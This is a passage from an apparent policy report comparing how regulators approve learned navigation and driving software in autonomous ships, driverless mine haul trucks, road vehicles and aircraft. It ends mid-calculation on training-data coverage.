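This method handles the vagueness of the COLREGs well, because experienced captains can judge whether a manoeuvre came too late without anyone putting a number on "ample time". It also works for a learned planner, since the captains judge only what the ship does. But it depends on the captains agreeing, and Kokubun reports that developers wanted to avoid experts giving different opinions on the same results. His schedule shows that all eight planner submissions for the four ships passed, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test is.

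For a learned planner, 84 encounters are not many. Suppose that they were a random sample and that the planner passed them all. The highest failure rate p still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − p)^84 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.5%,

or about one encounter in 28. The real scenarios are not random but standard, so a developer could train a learned planner on the same encounters that the captains will judge.

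A bigger gap is that the fast simulator assumes complete and accurate sensor data. The planner test therefore does not test perception, where a ship is most likely to use learned software. At sea, the system must recognise that a vessel may be trawling before it can avoid crossing behind it.

Japan tests perception separately, in simulation or on real equipment, but only for the tasks the applicant assigns to the system. In March 2025, a member of the ministry's working group asked whether inspectors would check the system's ability to detect floating debris. According to the minutes, MLIT's *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), officials replied that they would if the system was meant to detect debris, but not if people on board were expected to look out for it. This is reasonable on a crewed ship, but it means that an owner who later wants to remove the lookout can't rely on the original approval.

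### Putting numbers on risk, and keeping a crew

The risk assessment covers hazards that the planner test leaves out. Itoh (2026), in *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships*, gives a worked example in which a crew member makes a mistake while taking manual control near the quay. Analysts score frequency and severity on scales where each frequency point represents a factor of ten, then add the scores:

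risk index = frequency index + severity index.

If the mistake happens once per ship-year, its frequency index is 6. The severity index is 2, so the total is 8 and the applicant must reduce the risk. Better crew training lowers the assumed frequency to once in ten ship-years and the total to 7, but the applicant should still consider further measures.

The improvement in this example depends on a judgement that training makes the mistake ten times rarer. Itoh warns against overestimating the effect of such measures. With a learned model, even the starting error rate is hard to estimate, because nobody has a record of how often a new model misreads a scene on a given route. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would be enough to change the verdict in Itoh's example.

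The *Genbu* still sails with eight or nine people, but its operators expect a future crew of six. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) reports how six people handled a simulated engine room fire in October 2025. They aimed to release carbon dioxide into the engine room within ten minutes, and in two runs they did so in about seven and a half. In a third run, with the first engineer "injured" and out of contact, the release took 11 minutes 32 seconds. The log records no roll call before that release, which is a serious omission because that much carbon dioxide kills anyone still in the room.

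A ship's officers fight fires and look after casualties as well as navigating, so a flag state can't work out a safe crew size from the quality of the navigation system alone.

The *Genbu*'s class notation is a better guide to what the ship may do than public descriptions, which can make it sound more independent than it is. The Nippon Foundation calls the ship equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, meaning no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that ClassNK gave it the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). In ClassNK's scheme, level 2 means that people monitor the system, and level 3 means that the ship basically needs no human intervention.

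### Norway removes one safeguard at a time

The *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered container ship, entered commercial service in Norway in April 2022. BIMCO (2022), a shipping association, expected its crew to move to a control centre ashore in 2023, but this did not happen. Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's technology, later reported that the crew had fallen from five to three and would soon fall to two, and that people still stayed on the bridge at all times because the law required it.

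Progress since then has mostly been in supervising ships from shore. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* lists an approval in July 2025 for shore-based operation of one vessel, another in October for two vessels per operator, and a trial with three that began in February 2026. The three are the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric vessels belonging to the grocery group ASKO. This is still far from a ship sailing itself, since bridge teams were on board during the three-vessel trial.

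A smaller Norwegian vessel has gone further and operates with nobody on board. *Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre craft for underwater inspection, and its operators work ashore. From April 2025 a support vessel accompanied it so that people could observe it. In October the Norwegian Maritime Authority, with technical validation from DNV, allowed it to work without the escort, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Kongsberg quotes a manager at Reach who called this "a hard-fought victory" that took extensive reporting and risk assessments.

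Reach's chief operating officer told Offshore Energy that the company had proved safety and situational awareness equivalent to or better than those of crewed vessels. That proof can't have come from accident statistics, because half a year without an accident is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to six accidents a year. The claim must rest on the design, the procedures and what the observers saw.

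Observers can provide a lot of evidence, though. Someone on an escort vessel can compare what is visible with what the operator ashore has noticed, many times a day, without waiting for an accident. A flag state could ask for the same arrangement with a learned model and have every difference between the model's output and an experienced lookout's observations recorded. Time at sea also reveals problems that a hazard workshop would probably miss. *Reach Remote 1*, for example, occasionally lost its connection because seagulls were nesting on its satellite antennas.

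### An empty bridge in the open ocean

The concept study by ABS, Polaris, HD Hyundai and Avikus is at a much earlier stage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes its final product as a technical publication, so nobody has approved anything yet. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, the shipyard will look at changes to the hull and equipment, and ABS will review safety and compare the concept with current rules.

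Polaris's contribution may matter most. The company will use records from its own ships, including how quickly crews respond, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Say that an officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and that both ships are making 14 knots head-on. They close at 28 knots, so the alarm has to sound when they are at least

28 × 10/60 ≈ 4.7 nautical miles

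apart, plus whatever distance the manoeuvre needs. For a drifting fishing boat the figure is 2.3 miles. Radar should find a large ship in time, but a small wooden boat without AIS is a harder target. A limit on traffic density would not solve this, because the system can count only the boats it detects.

| Ship | What is automated or remote | People | Main evidence | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
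| *Genbu* | Collision avoidance, route following, berthing | 8 or 9 on board | Simulations judged by captains, risk assessment, tests at sea | People monitor the system; use within its ODD |
| *Yara Birkeland* | Navigation, mooring; supervision from shore | Bridge team on board | Staged trials | Bridge crew required; approved limit on ships per shore operator |
| *Reach Remote 1* | Operation from shore | None on board | Six months with an escort, reports, risk assessments | Remote operators in control |
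| Polaris ore carrier | Watchkeeping in quiet open ocean | Full crew, bridge empty at times | Study under way | Low-risk conditions only, if approved |

None of these ships has software making the decisions unsupervised with no crew on board. *Reach Remote 1* has no crew, but people control it, while the *Genbu* has software in control and a crew on board. Flag states and classification societies therefore have very little experience approving crewless ships run by unsupervised software, the case in which a general-purpose model would matter most.

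### Routes in other countries

The United Kingdom's Workboat Code, which covers craft under 24 metres, has an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes how the UK and Norwegian authorities jointly worked out a route to approval for *Reach Remote 1*, which Norway had already certified. Australia itself certified the sister vessel, *Reach Remote 2*. According to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*, that vessel's certificate of survey also covers the remote operations centre, whereas the MASS Code provides for separate certificates.

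Since January 2025, a South Korean law on autonomous ships has let the government waive ordinary rules for trials in designated waters. Singapore's port authority and the survey company Ocean Infinity also plan to test autonomous and remote operations in port waters, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026). The Singapore trials should be informative because a busy port is much harder to navigate than open ocean.

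The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (August 2026) gives no US approval criteria. It describes the voluntary Code as a way to gain experience before the mandatory version.

### What classification societies ask of learned software

Classification societies have considerable power over what gets built, because owners generally need a class certificate to get hull insurance and finance. Several had rules for autonomous vessels well before IMO did. Lloyd's Register published its first guidance in 2016 and Bureau Veritas in 2017, and ABS followed in 2021. DNV issued notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships because, TradeWinds reports, it saw a need for class standards years before any mandatory code. Most of this guidance is organised by functions such as navigation and how much people supervise them, so it doesn't depend on whether the software is learned.

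DNV also has a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, published in 2023. It applies to any industry and organises assurance as claims backed by evidence. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A recommended practice is voluntary unless a contract or a class rule refers to it, so a ship's navigation system can be approved without following it.

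ClassNK's work on the Japanese ships shows what a society requests in practice. *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Yamada, 2026) describes a "technology qualification" for functions that ClassNK considers new. The applicant states what the system is for, identifies what is novel about it, analyses how it could fail and carries out the necessary tests. This process would suit a learned model quite well if somebody recognises the learning as the novel part. If the applicant describes the product only as a "camera lookout system", the analysis may concentrate on the camera rather than the model.

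Yamada's list of documents for approval has no separate entry for training data, though ClassNK can request any other document it considers necessary, and a description of the development process might include the data. The table compares some of the listed evidence with what a surveyor would also need for a learned model. The last column is a judgement, not ClassNK policy.

| ClassNK's evidence | Use with written software | Needed as well for a learned model |
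|---|---|---|
| Documents on design and development | Trace each requirement to the code | Sources of the training data and known gaps in it |
| Results of software tests | Check that the program does what engineers intended | Error rates by type of object, light and weather, on data the developer never used |
| Factory, onboard and sea tests with a surveyor present | Check the installed equipment | A longer supervised period, since rare events may not occur during a short trial |
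| Documents on version control | Identify the installed program | The version of any general-purpose model underneath |

Error rates for each type of vessel matter more than an overall score. A detector that finds 99% of all vessels could still miss half of the small wooden boats if those make up only 2% of the test images. Monitoring after approval can catch some of these failures. The ministry plans to analyse data from all four Japanese ships as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The data will be much more useful if crews also record what the system missed, because a missed boat won't appear in the system's own list of detections.

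### Is approval ship by ship a good idea?

For now there seems to be no good alternative to approving ships one at a time. A remotely operated survey craft and a 325,000-tonne ore carrier have so little in common that a single detailed standard would probably fit neither. Individual approval also lets a flag state require an escort or a full crew at first and relax the conditions as evidence comes in. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that studied these projects, found that both the technology and the regulations were still immature. Under those conditions, a regulator learns a lot from working closely with a few applicants.

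The drawback is that each flag state may set its own standard for approval. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article for IMarEST, a professional institute of marine engineers, Liam Talbot warns of fragmentation if every supplier, class society and regulator interprets the Code separately. Talbot wants a common way to trace each requirement to the evidence for it and to whoever accepts that evidence. Without one, an owner could register a ship in the country that demands the least evidence. Coastal states can refuse entry, but they would need access to the evidence to decide which ships to refuse.

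Dependence on the applicant is the more serious problem for learned software. In Japan the applicant runs the simulations, organises the risk assessment and writes the test scenarios for route following. The outside captains provide a real check, but only on the scenarios they see. The institutions around the applicant are also closely connected. ClassNK helped to set the technical requirements, developed the evaluation methods and then assessed the ships, and the Nippon Foundation paid for both the demonstration projects and the safety assessment project. This may be unavoidable in a small field, and there is no sign that anyone acted improperly. But the applicant knows far more than the surveyor about where a learned model is weak, and has little reason to look for more weaknesses just before certification.

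Flag states could correct much of this fairly cheaply by keeping some test scenarios and camera recordings secret and running those tests themselves or through a classification society. Several flag states could share one collection, as long as they replaced any recordings that developers had seen. They should also publish how many systems failed and why, so that the next flag state to assess a system has more than a list of passes.

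## How do mine regulators approve driverless haul trucks?

In Western Australia, one of the first places to use driverless haul trucks, the company that runs a mine must notify the regulator and wait for an acknowledgement before it introduces them. The regulator does not strictly approve the trucks, and nobody certifies them the way a flag state certifies an autonomous ship. Instead, the state's mine safety law gives the company a duty to keep people safe so far as is "reasonably practicable".

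The main guidance on meeting this duty is a 30-page code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). Mining companies, equipment makers and officials wrote it over 18 months because the state's 1994 mining law did not specifically cover autonomous systems, according to the department's *Autonomous safety code a world first* (2015).

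### The 2015 code

The code applies to driverless trucks, loaders, drills and dozers at all mines except underground coal mines. It excludes remote operations centres, which is a large gap. *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*, from the Australian truck industry association HVIA, describes a Perth centre where the miner Fortescue oversees more than 200 driverless trucks. Under the MASS Code, a centre operating ships this way would need a separate certificate for each ship. The general duty of care still applies to people in the Perth centre, but the mining code gives no guidance on how many trucks one controller can safely oversee.

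Responsibility for identifying hazards falls on both "system builders", who design, supply and install the system, and "system operators", who use it. Both should take part in the first risk assessment of the site. The builder then tells the operator which risks remain, and the operator deals with them in the mine's safety plan.

One of the methods the code lists is layers of protection analysis, in which analysts estimate how likely it is that every safeguard against a dangerous event fails. Suppose a truck would hit something once a year if it had no safeguards, and it has three, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the expected rate is

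1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 collisions a year,

or one in a thousand years. If a single learned model provides two of the safeguards, for instance by both detecting obstacles and choosing the path, they may fail together. In the worst case the rate is then one in a hundred years. An analyst who counted three layers would have understated the risk tenfold.

One of the code's stated aims is to describe the role of "the competent person" in managing hazards, but the rest of the text mentions competent persons only twice, once in advising mines to assign commissioning tasks to them and once in describing their loss through staff turnover as a risk. The glossary doesn't define the term. In the chapter on training, competence means having the knowledge and skills to do a task safely and correctly, and the mine must document its assessment of each worker, so in practice the mine decides who is competent.

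During commissioning, these people test the safety systems, the trucks' performance and how well the parts work together, basing the tests on procedures that the builder recommends. This resembles the Japanese ship approvals, in which the applicant runs the simulations, except that no outside captains judge the results. For a learned model, the mine would need someone who can tell whether the supplier's tests include enough dust, darkness and unusual vehicles, and few mines are likely to have one on staff.

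The mining code goes further than the ship rules by saying that test results should be traceable to the version or type of the system. The MASS Code's model certificates have no field for the software version.

Mine planners should keep people and crewed vehicles away from driverless machines as much as possible. They should consider where to put entry and exit points, perimeter protection and signs, and whether to build separate roads for light vehicles. They should also consider where to put workshops, fuel stations and break rooms, because each one inside the autonomous area gives people a reason to enter. The mine also needs rules for switching an area between crewed and driverless operation.

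The code does not prescribe a fence height, a minimum distance or a type of gate. People may still be inside the separated area. *Autonomous mining*, a feature in MINE magazine, describes driverless trucks at Roy Hill working around the clock with excavators and support vehicles in dedicated zones. In an emergency, the mine should be able to isolate all or part of the area and shut down the machines. A rescue team should understand the controls before it enters, and may need an escort.

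A mine's roads change all the time, and some last only a few weeks. A truck that follows a map is safe only if somebody has surveyed the latest change and entered it correctly. The code lists two related risks: a failure to update survey plans, and a "virtual intersection" that exists in the software but not on the ground. In both cases the truck could follow its instructions correctly and still be in the wrong place. Planners should put road changes, and software updates that affect the mine's design, through a formal change process.

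The mine or the builder should approve a software change before anyone installs it, and review and test the system afterwards. They should keep a log, restrict who can alter settings and check periodically for unauthorised changes. These rules also make sense for learned software, but they include no measure of how much testing is enough after an update.

### What legal force does the code have?

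In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Most of the clauses on autonomous systems use "should", and a mine can use another method if it is at least as safe. However, a court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and rely on it to decide what was reasonably practicable. Inspectors may also cite it in an improvement notice, which orders a mine to fix a problem, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity.

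Goal-based ship rules are similarly flexible, but a shipowner has to persuade the flag state that an unusual method is equally safe before getting a certificate. A mine can record that judgement in its own risk assessment, and may never have to defend it unless an official questions it or somebody gets hurt. This suits a company that wants to try a learned obstacle detector, but the regulator may not find out how weak the argument was until after an accident.

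The code's legal status also became less clear when the law changed. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *What safety legislation applies to mining operations?* states that new work health and safety laws replaced the safety parts of the 1994 legislation on 31 March 2022. The regulator, WorkSafe WA, still refers to the 1994 Act on its web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. But the government business guide *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, from ABLIS, lists the code as a way to meet duties under work health and safety law. The regulator evidently still wants mines to use the code, even though part of its description of the paperwork is out of date.

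### What a mine must submit now

Under the 1994 law, a new mine had to submit a project management plan. An existing mine that introduced driverless trucks was supposed to submit an addendum covering, for example, how the system fails safely and what its limitations are. The 2022 regulations use different documents.

| Document | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mine safety management system | In place before mining starts | Sets out how the whole mine controls its risks |
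| Principal mining hazard management plan | Part of that system | Covers hazards that could kill several people, including roads and vehicle areas |
| Commencement notice | At least 45 days before a new mine opens | Describes the planned operations |
| Additional operations notice | At least 30 days before the change | Describes operations that are significantly different or bring new or increased risks |
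| High risk mining activity notification | Before the activity starts | Describes one of the listed activities |

The last of these is the most important for driverless trucks. In the WA Government's *Compliance forms for mining and exploration*, the entry that fits them covers introducing or substantially changing mobile "externally-controlled plant". Such plant also has its own regulation, 631E, under the WA Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020*.

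According to the WA Government's *Notification of high risk mining activity*, a form for explosives, a mine may carry out any listed activity only if the regulator has acknowledged its notice, a waiting period has passed, and the mine does the work "in the manner specified in the notice". The waiting period is 15 days for explosives in hot or reactive ground and, according to the WA Government's *HRA 14*, 30 days for high-voltage equipment. A mine that has already described its high-voltage equipment in a commencement or additional operations notice doesn't have to notify the regulator about it again, and the same probably holds for driverless trucks.

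The regulator acknowledges the notice rather than approving it, but still assesses its contents. The WA Government's *MON 2*, which covers commencement and additional operations notices, tells mines to give enough detail "for the application to be properly assessed" and warns that officials may request more. A mine that adds operations must also attach the relevant changes to its safety management system.

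In about a month, a regulator can read documents and ask questions but cannot test a learned model independently. Norway, by comparison, kept an escort vessel beside *Reach Remote 1* for six months. The condition that the mine follow its notice may therefore be the regulator's best tool. If the notice names the learned components and describes how they were tested, the mine has to work within that description. If it mentions only an "obstacle detection system", the mine could argue that a learned replacement still fits.

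### Does the August 2026 traffic code cover driverless trucks?

*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), an approved code under the 2020 Act from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, devotes less than two of its 109 pages to autonomous machines. Much of that section repeats the 2015 code, which had companies satisfy the regulator through a project management plan. The new code refers instead to "high-risk mining activity notification" and directs readers to the 2015 code for details.

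The new section doesn't cover learned software, but it does add some practical hazards, such as overwatering. Mines spray roads to keep dust down, and a truck that brakes on a soaked road can slide. Under the section, companies should also consider whether they have access to enough automation knowledge to assess a project, which partly addresses the problem that "competent person" is undefined.

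Other parts of the 2026 code were written with drivers in mind. The code recommends that a "competent and authorised operator" always be in control while the engine is running, and that mines have controls to prevent a vehicle from moving when the operator's seat is empty. A driverless truck cannot follow the second recommendation. The code contains no express exception for driverless trucks, so a mine would have to rely on the general freedom to use another method that is at least as safe.

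The list of machines that companies might automate has also grown since 2015 and now includes road trains, the long multi-trailer trucks that carry ore and freight. HVIA notes that driverless heavy vehicles work on private roads because they are not yet legal on public ones, but according to the 2026 code, the public can often use a mine's main access road. A driverless road train there would lack much of the protection that a closed pit gives haul trucks.

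### Other jurisdictions

Each Australian state regulates its own mines. Burns (2022), then chief inspector in New South Wales, explains in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation Considerations for autonomous mining equipment* that most states have adopted a common model law with minor amendments, and that the federal government has no overriding powers.

The NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* covers control plans and the movement of mobile plant. The state also has a notification scheme for listed high-risk activities, which lets the regulator review a mine's planning and controls (NSW Resources Regulator, *High risk activities notification*). The mine must attach the relevant parts of its safety management system to the notification (NSW Resources Regulator, *Notifying the Regulator of a high risk activity*, 2022). The state's specific guidance on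 autonomous mining machines dates from September 2020, five years after Western Australia's.

Queensland has separate laws for coal mines and for other mines. According to MINE, the guidance note on autonomous machines in coal mining dates from January 2022. For metal mines and quarries, the Queensland Government's *Mining and Quarrying Safety and Health Regulation 2017* (2017) makes the site senior executive responsible for consulting workers on risk management and for coordinating risk management across the mine. This coordination is useful for driverless haulage because a change by the road crew can endanger someone in a different team.

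In the United States, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration does not approve the driving software of surface haul trucks. Since 2024 it has required mines to keep a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment, which includes evaluating new technology that could improve safety. Its inspectors must visit every surface mine at least twice a year, but they can't learn much about a driverless truck's neural network by watching the truck from the roadside.

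In Chile, a mine needs the regulator's approval for its mining method and for major changes to it. If officials treat driverless haulage as a major change, they have more power before work starts than Australian regulators do. They approve how the mine will operate but do not certify the truck's software.

China is the most important comparison because its fleets are so large. In 2024 guidance, the National Mine Safety Administration and other agencies set a target of using robots or intelligent equipment for at least 30% of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. There is a good safety argument for this, since automation removes drivers from the pit, but a regulator with an adoption target has a reason to be lenient about the evidence for each system. China also requires safety marks for some mining equipment, mainly for underground use, so it relies more on product certification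 than Australia does.

### What ISO 17757 adds

The 2015 code leaves most technical requirements to "relevant standards". One of its examples is ISO 17757, an international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, which was then still under development. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2017 and revised it in 2019.

ISO 17757 sets requirements for the machine and the system around it, covering braking, steering, positioning, the digital map, object detection, navigation, radio networks and the supervisor's controls. It also deals with access to the "autonomous operating zone". Engineers can use it as a list of functions to specify and test, which the Western Australian code does not provide. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so the standard does not turn mine regulation into a certification system.

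For safety functions, engineers combine it with more general standards such as ISO 13849, which is also on the 2015 code's list. ISO 13849 grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Its second-highest grade means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate for a brake circuit from the failure rates of its parts and the number of backups.

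The estimate covers random hardware faults. For software, the general standards rely mainly on the development process, in which engineers specify each function, write the code and check it against the specification. When a camera network fails to recognise a dusty pickup, there is no broken part or faulty line of code to find. A mine operator could comply with the standard for the brakes, radio and emergency stop and still know very little about how often the network misses a vehicle.

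### How much of the safety comes from the site?

Mine regulators can manage without certifying trucks largely because the mine operator controls the truck's surroundings, which a shipowner can't do in open water. The table shows what would happen to each safeguard if a learned model drove the truck. The last column is a judgement about a typical system.

| Safeguard | Source | With a learned model driving |
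|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry, barriers, trained staff | Site | Unchanged |
| Road width, slope, drainage and surface | Site | Unchanged |
| Surveyed map and lanes | Site and software | Kept if a separate program stops the truck when it leaves its lane |
| Permission to enter a stretch of road | Central software | Kept if the model cannot override it |
| Position reports from crewed vehicles | Equipment on those vehicles | Kept if the central system still uses them |
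| Stopping for an unexpected object | Truck's sensors and software | Only as good as the model, unless a separate detector can also apply the brakes |
| Emergency stop | People, radio and brakes | Kept if it bypasses the model |

Most of the safeguards could survive, then, although several depend on how engineers connect the model to the rest of the system. The road itself also matters more than one might think. The 2026 code gives a formula for the distance in metres that a driver needs to stop:

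distance = (R + B)V / 3.6 + V² / (254(d + 0.01g)),

where R is the reaction time and B the brake delay in seconds, V is the speed in km/h, d is a friction factor and g is the slope in percent, negative when downhill. At 40 km/h on a flat, dry road with d = 0.47 and a total delay of two seconds, a truck needs about 36 metres. If a water cart has soaked a 10% downhill slope and friction falls to 0.2 (an assumed figure), it needs about 85 metres. Software that cut the delay to half a second would save only 17 metres, so the driver of the water cart can affect the stopping distance more than the software developer can. In the other direction, a general-purpose model that took 30 seconds to answer, as in the Norwegian ferry trial, would let the truck travel 333 metres before braking began.

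The safeguard that depends most on the model is stopping for something the central system isn't tracking, such as a person on foot or a vehicle whose position transmitter has failed. The expected number of collisions a year is the number of these encounters multiplied by the chance that the truck fails to stop. With 1,000 encounters a year and a 1% chance of failure, the expected number is ten. If entry controls cut the encounters to ten a year, the same software would average one collision a decade.

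Good separation can make up for a mediocre detector, which is the main reason to think that a mine is a better place than a shipping lane to introduce learned software. But separation also makes the detector's faults hard to find, because encounters are rare. To be 95% confident that the detector fails in fewer than 1% of encounters, a mine needs about 300 encounters without a failure, which would take 30 years at ten a year. A clean record at a well-run mine is weak evidence about the model, and it should not be used to argue for letting the same trucks mix with ordinary traffic. Staged tests are much more informative. A mine can put dummies, pickups and fallen rocks in front of a truck hundreds of times, in dust and at night, in an area with nobody in it.

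Separation also fails sometimes, as in the collisions at Jimblebar and other Australian mines. People who have to work inside the autonomous area, such as excavator operators, surveyors and mechanics, are the most exposed because a perimeter fence doesn't protect them.

The greater danger in the long run is probably that mines will relax site controls because the trucks seem more capable. A truck that can recognise a pickup and predict where it will go is worth more if the mine can then let pickups in freely, build fewer separate roads and survey less often. Each of these changes would save money and look reasonable by itself, but together they would make safety depend less on the site, which an inspector can check, and more on the model, which an inspector mostly can't. When a mine notifies a regulator that it is introducing a learned model, the regulator should ask which site controls the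 mine intends to loosen and seek separate evidence for each one.

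## Which other sectors already have rules written for learned software?

Neither the MASS Code nor Western Australia's mining codes set requirements specific to learned software. Regulators of cars, aircraft and machinery have thought about this for longer and have chosen different methods. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving rely on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out how a developer should collect data, train a model and check it. Under EU machinery law, an outside examiner must assess some learned safety systems.

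The sectors' rules differ in whether they mention machine learning, whether the model must be fixed before approval, what the developer must show about training data, and who monitors performance afterwards. This comparison is provisional because all of these rules are so new. As of 5 December 2026, the driving and machinery regulations are both several weeks from taking effect, and EASA's first set of rules is a proposal.

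### Cars, buses and lorries

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted identical rules for automated driving in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A vehicle made in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to write into its own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

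Regulation No. 185 should take effect at the end of January 2027. Under the United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Objections on that scale are unlikely, since the parties that voted in June did so unanimously. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice is the better authority.

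The regulation covers systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined ODD, in vehicles from small cars to heavy lorries. It contains few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the vehicle-rulemaking website GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces the session report that contains this remark.

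The main claim in the manufacturer's safety case is that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. A supporting claim might be that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop, supported by results from track tests, simulations and public roads. The approval authority reviews the claims and evidence, and audits the manufacturer's analysis of the situations the car could meet.

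A safety case works for learned software because nobody has to interpret the network's inner workings, but it covers only the situations the manufacturer thought of. If the manufacturer didn't consider a pedestrian carrying a mattress, the case will contain no claim about one, and the authority will notice the gap only if its own staff think of it.

The human benchmark is also loosely defined. Under guidance proposed in July, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good driving, and no approach takes priority. The MASS Code's "conventional ship" is just as loosely defined, though the vehicle manufacturer would at least have to explain its choice.

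In the safety management system audit, auditors assess the company rather than the car. They check who makes safety decisions, whether those people are competent and how the company manages risk over the system's whole life. Simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria, a requirement that ship regulators could easily copy. Japan's fast simulator for ship planners assumes perfect sensor data, and the applicant would have to justify that assumption in a credibility review.

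The United Kingdom pointed out in September that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them. A guidance document should help, and its drafters hope it will be adopted in March 2027.

#### How the driving rules treat learned models

The drafters discussed AI, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a December 2025 paper from two industry associations on the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence". But the regulation has no separate requirements for what the industry calls "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned model runs from sensors to steering. These are listed as a subject for a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2028 and January 2029.

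Japan has started the discussion with a paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan accepts that end-to-end models can respond flexibly to traffic and need less detailed maps, but is concerned that people can't see how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. It wants governments to agree on the problems first, then consider whether these models need their own requirements, and only then amend the regulation. That order is reasonable, but it means the regulation will apply to end-to-end models for at least a year, and probably longer, before governments settle the special problems these models raise.

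The clearest statement on whether the model must stay fixed is in guidance that WP.29 adopted in June 2024. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) says that developers should validate AI before deployment, and that an update should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. A car that kept learning on the road without anyone checking the result would be hard to reconcile with this guidance.

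Training data is largely a matter for the safety case. A separate UN group on AI is writing a reference document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the April draft, which lists risks at five stages: specification, model design and training, data management, verification, and monitoring in use. The group missed its deadline and now has until June 2027 to finish. Because the document is only a reference, it will not require anyone to show where their data came from.

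The Netherlands proposed a different solution in October: an "AI management system" that authorities would audit alongside the maker's existing safety and cybersecurity systems. It would cover data, training, verification and changes to the model. Its advocates present it as a way to avoid AI-specific product tests and repeated approvals, which would suit companies that retrain often. But auditing a company's procedures doesn't show whether its current model can detect a cyclist in fog, so the audits would work better as an addition to testing than as a replacement for it.

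After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authorities, and each vehicle records safety-relevant data. The European Commission has been looking for measurements that give a warning before anyone crashes. It tested two, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

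Ships could use the distance of closest approach in the same way, and it would produce data much faster than accidents do. But both cars and ships would still need a second sensor or a human observer to find objects that the learned model never detected.

National approaches differ in method. California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then without one, and finally for public service, much as Norway did with *Reach Remote 1*. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for keeping an authorised vehicle safe throughout its use. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions. Those provisions could matter for mining too, because Chinese firms supply many driverless trucks.

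### Aircraft

Engineers normally get aircraft software approved by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and showing that their tests have exercised it. This does not work for a neural network, because the code that runs it is short and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody wrote. EASA developed a substitute called "learning assurance" in a concept paper whose second issue came out on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

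EASA worked out much of the method with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in two projects on computer vision. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, one covered landing guidance and the other the detection of nearby aircraft. A camera system that finds the runway can illustrate the steps, using invented numbers.

#### From the ODD to the data

The developer first defines what the system should do and where. For the runway camera, the ODD would give ranges for distance, approach angle, height of the sun, visibility and rain, and list the types of runway. This is much more detailed than a typical ODD for a ship, because the next step depends on that detail.

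From the ODD the developer derives requirements for the data. These cover where each image came from, how accurately people labelled it and whether anyone could have altered it since. Two further requirements are harder to meet. The data must be complete, so that it covers the whole ODD, and representative, so that it reflects the conditions the aircraft will actually encounter. If the ODD has six conditions and the developer divides each into five bands, there are

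5⁶ = 15,625

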